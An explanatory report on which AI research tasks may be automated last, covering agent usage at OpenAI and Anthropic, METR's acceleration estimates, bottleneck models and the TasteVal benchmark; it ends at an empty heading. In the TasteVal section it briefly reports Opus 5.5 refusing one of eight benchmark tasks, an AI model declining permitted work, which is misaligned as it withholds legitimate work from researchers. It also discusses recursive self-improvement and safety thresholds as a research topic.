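# Which AI research tasks will be automated last, and what past AI breakthroughs suggest

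## What does AI research consist of, and how much of it does AI already do?

AI research and development is all the work that produces better AI systems, from choosing a question to the final training run of a new model. The leading AI companies, which include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, want AI systems to take over much of this work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive expects an automated AI researcher by 2028 and that DeepMind's chief executive thought in 2025 that one was a few years away.

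AI systems already write most of the code and run many of the experiments at the leading companies. People still choose the research directions and judge the results. If AI systems did that too, they could design and build their own successors, and the supply of chips would probably limit progress more than the supply of researchers.

### From an idea to a released model

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers. In pretraining, which comes first and uses most of the data, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text from the text before it, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Developers then shape the model's skills and behaviour in post-training, either by showing it examples of good answers or by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever earned a high score.

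Suppose a researcher suspects that repetitive web pages make poor training text, and that filtering them out would give a better model for the same cost. To test this, the researcher writes a filter, builds two datasets and trains two small models that differ only in their training text. The researcher then compares the models' prediction errors and their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking them. Each experiment uses compute, the processing power needed for training and testing, often counted in hours on one chip (GPU-hours). No company has enough compute to try every idea its staff have, so somebody has to decide which experiments to run.

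If the filtered text gives better results, the researcher has to check whether the gain was luck, or whether the filter let through pages that contain the benchmark's answers. The team then tests the filter on larger models, since an advantage in a small model can fade in a big one. If the gain holds up, the team uses the filter in the core pretraining run, which may occupy many thousands of chips for weeks. Engineers watch that run for signs of failure, relying on what Chan and colleagues describe as rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. The model then goes through post-training and safety tests. After release, other engineers keep it running for users, which is called inference or serving.

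An improvement reaches the public only if all of these steps go right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of the company's own use of AI, points out that a failure at any one step can hold up the rest.

Researchers can now give much of this work to agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) distinguishes a chatbot, which answers questions, from an agent, which can use outside tools, inspect files, run commands and create or change documents over many steps. In the example above, an agent could write the filter, start both training jobs and plot the results. Deciding whether training text is the right thing to work on comes before these steps.

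### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. Their standard source in the United States is O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations. It is too coarse for AI research. One task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

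Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at something finer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published it in June 2026. It divides the work of a frontier AI company into six phases:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training and test runs, hardware, and serving the model to users.
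- **Analyse:** experiments, models, deployment and other people's work.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions.

The phases break down into over sixty tasks. "Run", for instance, consists of monitoring training and test runs, keeping the clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the public service reliable. Epoch split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It divided tasks involving research taste even more finely. Research taste is skill at deciding what to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. One such decision is whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe. People in the field disagree about when AI will be able to make these decisions, and broader categories would have hidden that disagreement.

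Epoch's staff then gave each task a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | All of the work |
| 1 | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as before |
| 2 | Assists, with real gains on parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction | Make the calls and join the pieces |
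| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Works autonomously from end to end | Little or nothing |

The ratings are the staff's own judgement, and Epoch AI calls them quite subjective. A bigger problem is that an average over sixty tasks would give writing a summary memo the same weight as choosing a research direction, even though AI systems might not need the memo and could hardly do without a direction. Epoch also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list drawn from human workflows would miss. The list is therefore better for seeing which tasks remain than for measuring how far automation has progressed.

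### What agents do at OpenAI

Most public evidence about AI's research ability comes from benchmarks, but Chan and colleagues warn that these mainly test software engineering and provide little evidence of how well AI generates or ranks ideas. AI companies' internal figures cover more of the work, though each needs some explanation.

The most quoted figure is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. As recently as May, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. Agent-workdays measure running time, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 hours of agents running for each eight-hour human day, counting all parallel agents and the helper agents they launch. Six hours an agent spends on a useless search count as much as six hours spent fixing a serious bug. By October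 the figure had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's follow-up study, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch's categories and measured each in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest share. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few still came. High-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens. This is good evidence that people have not handed planning over to agents, but weaker evidence about how much agents influence it, because a decision to drop a project takes only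 a sentence, while the project's code may take a million tokens.

How often do the agents succeed? OpenAI had an AI classifier judge tasks whose true outcome it could find, and grouped them by how long a person would have needed. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had involved at least one human intervention. The November study used a revised method and counted only success without any intervention:

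| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate over those months, so the rise may partly reflect better choices about what to give agents, as well as better agents.

The averages also cover tasks with very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that, from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving. These results don't fit the common picture of AI as a strong coder that lacks judgement, because monitoring a run seems to need experienced judgement, while writing serving code is plain engineering. Some of the gap may come from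 which monitoring and coding jobs researchers chose to give the agents.

OpenAI's researchers value the tools highly. In a survey of 101 people for the November study, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, but said that OpenAI's agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

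### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, working out what to try next). The company has more data on engineering than on research. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

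Anthropic accepts that lines of code overstate progress, because they measure quantity and not quality. Some of the new code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of error, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not speed up the next model by four years. Writing code faster can also shift the delay to later steps, and human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent reported about four times as much output as without AI. That is half the ratio in lines of code, and Anthropic suspects that even this was too high.

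Anthropic's success rates look higher than OpenAI's, but the two are not comparable, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take a human. Anthropic also uses another instance of Claude to judge success. On the most open-ended tasks in Anthropic's coding sessions, Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May 2026. In one of these successes, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible, which would normally have taken two to three days.

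In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the same as level 4 on Epoch's scale, where Claude does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) adds that AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

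凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method behind the 26% figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, chat messages and documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude, Anthropic's own model, investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of automation. The index weights tasks by human working time, as The Rundown AI notes, so an important decision that takes an afternoon counts for very little.

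These numbers don't measure how much faster the models themselves improve. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. According to Globaia's summary, the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

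### Research intern, automated researcher, full automation

Companies announce milestones in automating AI research under names that are easy to confuse. OpenAI defines an automated research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It announced in September 2026 that it had one. That claim is somewhat hard to square with the 35% unaided success rate a month later on tasks of four to eight hours, but the definition allows for human direction and sets no level of reliability.

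OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, though still under human supervision.

Full automation means that AI systems do all of the work without needing human researchers. Every task that still mattered would then be at 5 on Epoch's scale. Anthropic's closest term is full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system autonomously designs and develops its own successor. People might still supervise such a system for safety, but the research would no longer depend on them.

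People still do the tasks that separate the intern from full automation, and OpenAI expects the least automatable of these to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Four tasks are the main candidates to be automated last. The first is choosing experiments, which means deciding which tests of a given problem are worth the compute and what their results mean. The second is choosing problems, which comes earlier and includes knowing when to abandon one. The third is having new ideas, which means coming up with methods nobody has tried rather than tuning existing ones. The fourth is scale-up, which means taking a method that worked in a small test and using it in a training run thousands of times larger, where a wrong decision can waste weeks of a company's compute.

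## How much can one unautomated task slow research?

In Anthropic's 26% figure, a task that takes up a tenth of researchers' time counts as a tenth of the work. But it can affect the pace of research far more than that, because the rest of the work may have to wait for it.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent coding, running experiments and writing up, and 10 spent deciding what to try. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, that part takes 9 days. Deciding still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and runs about 5.3 times faster than before. Even if AI could do the 90 days of work instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it can't run more than ten times faster.

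Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, used this reasoning in 1967 to show the limits of computers with many processors, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work runs s times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new duration as a share of the old one. It is the sum of the unaccelerated part, 1 − p, and the accelerated part, which has shrunk from p to p/s. As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p).

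Deciding took up 10% of the original project, but it takes up 53% of the accelerated one (10 of 19 days). Halving the time spent deciding would make the accelerated project 36% faster, compared with only 5% for the original. The hours spent on each task before automation are therefore a poor guide to which task will matter most afterwards.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work as before. Code output could then at most double, however fast AI wrote the code. Since output rose eightfold, the extra code must need less of the other work, and much of it is probably worth less. Engineers may be using it to test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

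Research is more flexible than Amdahl's law assumes. The law treats a project as a fixed list of steps, each of which needs a fixed amount of work. But if coding becomes much faster, a team can try five versions of an idea and spend less time deciding which is best. Economists use production functions to model how far one kind of work can replace another.

### Labour and compute in one formula

A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. For AI research, the usual inputs are research labour, which includes agents doing researchers' work, and experimental compute, the part of a lab's compute that goes to test runs. Economists often combine them in a form with a constant elasticity of substitution:

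Y = (a·L^r + (1 − a)·C^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, L is labour, C is experimental compute and a is the weight on labour. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of either limits output. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^a × C^(1 − a).

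Take equal weights, and set labour, compute and output all at 1 to begin with. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

Ten times the labour gives 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the output. A hundred times the labour gives 1.98 times, and no amount of labour can raise it past 2. If the lab with ten times the labour also picks its experiments so well that each GPU-hour yields twice as much useful information, C counts as 2, and output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 3.3 times.

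With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and the formula becomes (0.5√L + 0.5√C)². Ten times the labour now gives 4.3 times the output. Also doubling the yield of compute adds comparatively little.

| Elasticity | 4× labour | 10× labour | 100× labour | 10× labour and 2× yield from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 30 | 5.2 |

In the top row, a lab that already has ten times the labour gains far more from choosing better experiments than from another tenfold increase in workers. In the bottom row, it gains more from the extra workers. Agents that only write code faster add to L. Experimental taste, the skill of designing and interpreting experiments, raises what the lab gets out of C, and the compute multiplier is one measure of that gain. So how much of a bottleneck taste is depends heavily on σ.

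### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity σ from how AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute, so the size of the shift can be used to estimate σ. The data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year.

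The simple version of the calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other. But frontier models grew enormously over those years, so an experiment near the size of the latest model became much more expensive, even though compute got cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran another version, which divides a company's research compute by its training compute to count how many near-frontier experiments it could run. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and this version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

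Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. In the simple version, changing how they priced compute lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

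Much depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Whitfill and Wu show that if it is below 1, AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips cannot cause explosive growth in algorithm quality unless each advance makes the next one sufficiently easier to find. They consider this exception fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers alone could have caused the explosive growth.

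Both of them later wrote a paper with seven others that calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies settle the question by experiment. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure how much progress each made. Since this would be expensive, the paper also proposes a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

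### Jones's model of bottlenecks

A bottleneck may be a single task within a broad category such as labour or compute. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) splits research into a continuous range of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. In its model, how much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the tasks limit one another. The last is represented by a parameter θ (theta), which is 1 when strength in one task fully makes up for weakness in another and falls below zero as bottlenecks get worse.

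At θ = −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is a harmonic mean of the tasks, so the weakest tasks largely determine it. Amdahl's law combines speeds in the same way. Jones reports that earlier work on hundreds of scientific and technical fields estimated θ at about −1 for the typical field. That work compared people on research teams, not machines, so it is only indirect evidence for AI research.

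Suppose a lab spends a third of its budget on machines and two thirds on people. If the machines became infinitely good at their present tasks, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. Amdahl's law would give 1.5, because two thirds of the work remains. The other factor of 1.5 comes from moving the money no longer needed for the machine tasks to the human ones.

Taking over more tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely good AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, progress would be 4 times as fast. If it took over 90% of them, progress would be 225 times as fast. AI would need to take over about half of the human tasks to make progress even 10 times as fast, no matter how good it was at its other tasks.

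After AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, one fifteenth of the original work remains, so Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 15. Jones's model gives 225 (15 times 15) because it assumes, generously, that the lab can put its entire budget into the remaining work and buy fifteen times as much of it at the old price. That might work if the remaining task were labelling data. If it is choosing research directions, the lab would have to find fifteen times as many people with good judgement at the same wage, and keep them from duplicating one another's work. The true gain would probably be much closer to 15.

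The share of tasks left to people may not stay fixed, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats research tasks as complements, but assumes that each advance in AI both makes AI research labour cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of experimental compute.

The technology itself can also contain bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training system with two parts, where AI helps improve only one. If the total cost is the sum of the two parts' costs, further progress on the improved part soon makes little difference, because the other part accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If a piece of chip code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to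 help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less with designing new model architectures. Progress could therefore be fast at first and then slow down.

### Can labs get round a shortage of compute?

Testing an idea about training requires training a model, and as frontier models grow, the test has to be larger to be convincing. More efficient training methods do not remove this need, because they make the frontier run and the experiment more powerful in the same proportion. Agents also use compute, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

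Whitfill and Wu note that labs short of compute can replace some experiments with careful design and use small tests in place of large ones. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier model's compute gives a reliable answer, a lab can run a thousand tests with the compute of one full-size run. Both approaches depend on skills that AI has not yet taken over: choosing experiments and judging whether a small result will hold at full size. A compute shortage therefore makes those skills more valuable, and improving them would have a similar effect to adding chips.

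The lab can also buy more chips, or take them from other uses. METR saw no significant bottleneck in experimental compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months. That is the best-informed outside judgement available, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even if METR is right, compute could still be essential, because Anthropic may be able to obtain more of it.

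### How much faster is Anthropic progressing?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It estimated that the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast in the year after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

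Other reasonable ways of calculating the figure gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last result may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work could be different.

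METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that ruling out training compute leaves experimental compute unexamined. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which has an elasticity of 1. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company expands its experimental compute to match, so 55% of the gain is attributed to AI and 45% to compute. This split attributes 44% of METR's 80% to AI and 36% to compute, in percentage points. The calculation assumes that extra compute costs no more than existing compute. Tadepalli estimates that AI would get the full 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about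 2.5 times with each doubling.

METR's and Tadepalli's shares partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the chips because its agents had produced more ideas to test, it is fair to give AI some credit for the purchase. But Tadepalli's lower share is more useful for estimating how fast research would go on a fixed stock of chips.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic doubt in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited that jump to coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic's acceleration might be the same one-off gain a year later. This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025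 quite well, but it does less to explain why METR thinks AI is the main cause now.

The measured speed-up is too uncertain to reveal the elasticity. Anthropic's staff said in March that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. If research labour really had risen fourfold, with experimental compute unchanged, the production function above would predict a 1.6-fold speed-up with an elasticity of 0.5, 2.0-fold with an elasticity of 1, and 2.3-fold with an elasticity of 2. METR's 95% interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, includes all three. The predictions diverge sharply only when labour grows much more than fourfold, so a doubling of the pace of research is not evidence that bottlenecks are weak.

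The speed-up also won't necessarily compound. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that each one-point gain on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. From engineers' reports, they roughly estimated that the actual gain since coding agents arrived was 9%, though they think it has been rising.

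What caused a speedup matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. To meet it, progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than extra compute (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had done so by mid-July.

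### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of pretraining loss, which is a model's average prediction error before any post-training. This measure depends less on the choice of benchmarks. OpenAI measured it for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data.

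Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The slope measures how fast the models improved at prediction, but both larger training runs and better methods lower loss, so research did not necessarily become seven times faster.

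Loss also fails to measure much of what makes a model useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend while broader capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they turn a longer written answer into a better one.

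The slope cannot show how much of the fall is due to AI. OpenAI's researchers have said that Codex helped with key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is some evidence that AI contributed, but Pachocki expects the burst of AI-assisted discoveries in training methods to come later, perhaps in 2027. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation in which AI contributed almost nothing. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research paying off at once. Larger runs could then have followed quickly because the company already had the chips.

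The timing favours gw's account, at least for the start of the break. Any research that lowered loss in February must have happened earlier, and in May OpenAI's agents were still running for fewer hours than its researchers worked. AI could have contributed more to the improvements since then.

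## Can AI choose good experiments?

When chips are scarce, choosing better experiments lets a lab learn more from each GPU-hour. This skill is easiest to test when the researcher is given the problem, such as how to get better training text. Experimental taste is skill at choosing experiments for a given problem.

### What makes an experiment good

An experiment is worth the compute if its result could change what the researcher does next. If everyone already expects the web-text filter from the earlier example to help, the lab learns very little by confirming it, and could use the same GPU-hours to answer an open question. The experiment should also be no larger than its question requires.

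The experiment should also change one thing at a time. A researcher who adds the filter and raises the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model's numbers) in the same run cannot tell which change improved the model. The filter may even have made the model worse, while the higher learning rate more than made up for it. Combining changes can still be a reasonable risk if the researcher only wants a better score, but it provides less information for planning later experiments.

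Noise can also make a useless change look like an improvement. Training involves random choices, such as the model's starting numbers and the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe end with different scores. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, one run that beats the old score by 0.4 points is weak evidence of a real gain. Trying many changes makes this worse. If a researcher tests 20 changes that have no effect, running each once, the highest score will on average be about 0.9 points above the recipe's true average. A careful researcher therefore runs the same recipe a few times before testing any changes, varying only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices), and later ignores gains smaller than the spread in those scores.

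### How TasteVal separates taste from coding

When one agent both chooses the experiments and writes the code, a high score might reflect good judgement or just good programming. *TasteVal*, a benchmark published in October (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), gives the two jobs to different agents.

The model being tested acts as the Researcher, which describes each experiment in words and never writes, runs or sees the code. A second agent, the Coder, carries out the experiment and reports the measurements without interpreting them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether a model or a person is directing it. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder sends it back instead of filling the gap itself. Two AI monitors check their messages. One looks for descriptions that are too vague or contain code, and the other looks for reports that contain research advice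 or leak hidden scores.

The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing pretraining data, pretraining small language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that solutions can't end up in a model's training data, but they published one task they had left out of the benchmark. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, yet every language counts equally in the score. So the Researcher has to work out how many times a model can usefully reread the same Zulu pages, as well as which pages are junk. The sample first experiment gives each language an equal share, filters nothing and leaves every training setting at its default. It probably won't score well,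 but later experiments can be compared with it.

Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and at most 120 hours of elapsed time. After every submission, the Researcher sees a score on a validation set. The final result comes from a separate test set whose scores stay hidden, so tuning a method to the quirks of the validation data doesn't help.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task. They had the same Coder and budgets as the models, but no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task, whereas a model's result is an average over six runs per task. A model that matches the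 baseline has therefore done as well as the best of a few experts, and probably better than the typical one.

### The compute multiplier

TasteVal expresses experimental taste as a compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a score divided by the compute a model needs to reach the same score. It uses the final score of the weaker run, because both runs reached that score. For example, if an expert ends a 40-hour run with a score that a model reaches after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2, regardless of what it achieves in the remaining 20. If the model instead ends its 40-hour run with a lower score, which the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

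Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. They compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, because comparing every model directly with the experts would make very weak models look alike and would not show how far ahead of the experts a model finished. They then convert the results into expert units using models that overlap with both reference points. The conversion rate varies up to ninefold between tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

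A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same chip, not in the same time on half as many chips. The two differ because a researcher who runs forty experiments one after another, rather than all at once, can learn from each before planning the next.

### Opus 5.5 overtakes the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The last column of this selection rescales final scores so that a deliberately naive submission gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1, regardless of how quickly the model reached its score.

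| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

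Opus 5.5 is very likely more efficient than the expert baseline on these tasks, though the difference could be anything from slight to fourfold. It refused to attempt one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changes its multiplier (2.25). Its runs cost $282 on average, including chips and all the agents, compared with $9,123 for an expert's runs, including salary.

The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. An unusual task tends to shift all the models together, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's score. Until GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with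 no significant change of pace.

TasteVal's published results stop at Opus 5.5. METR (2026) found that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, which are tasks whose results a program can score. METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task about training a small language model faster. That task doesn't separate choosing experiments from coding them, so the improvement may be in either.

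### Why the multiplier grew faster than the scores

The two trends are compatible because research on a fixed problem has diminishing returns. The first few good experiments raise the score a lot, and later ones raise it less for the same compute. If an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, then a model that scores 0.8 after 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 0.25, one that scores 0.9 has 0.5, and one that scores 1.0 has 1. Between the weakest and the strongest of these models, the final score rises by a quarter and the multiplier quadruples.

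The real results follow this pattern. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.8, the final score rose by 44% and the multiplier tripled. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose by only another 13%, but the multiplier became 2.7 times as high. Among weaker models, the score rose more than the multiplier did. GPT-5's final score was more than double o1's, but its multiplier was only 1.7 times as high. An expert passes both scores within the first few hours, so the difference between them is worth little compute.

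The jump in December 2025 may therefore have happened partly because the models were close to the experts' level, where even steady gains in final score would make the multiplier grow rapidly. Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's calculations fits this explanation. When they cut every run short, while progress was still easy, the multiplier's recent doubling time got longer and the doubling time of final scores fell, to 10.5 months for five-hour runs. The multiplier is still the right number for estimating how much compute better taste saves, but "doubling every three months" makes the improvement in research results sound much faster than it has been.

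### Judging noise and abandoning bad runs

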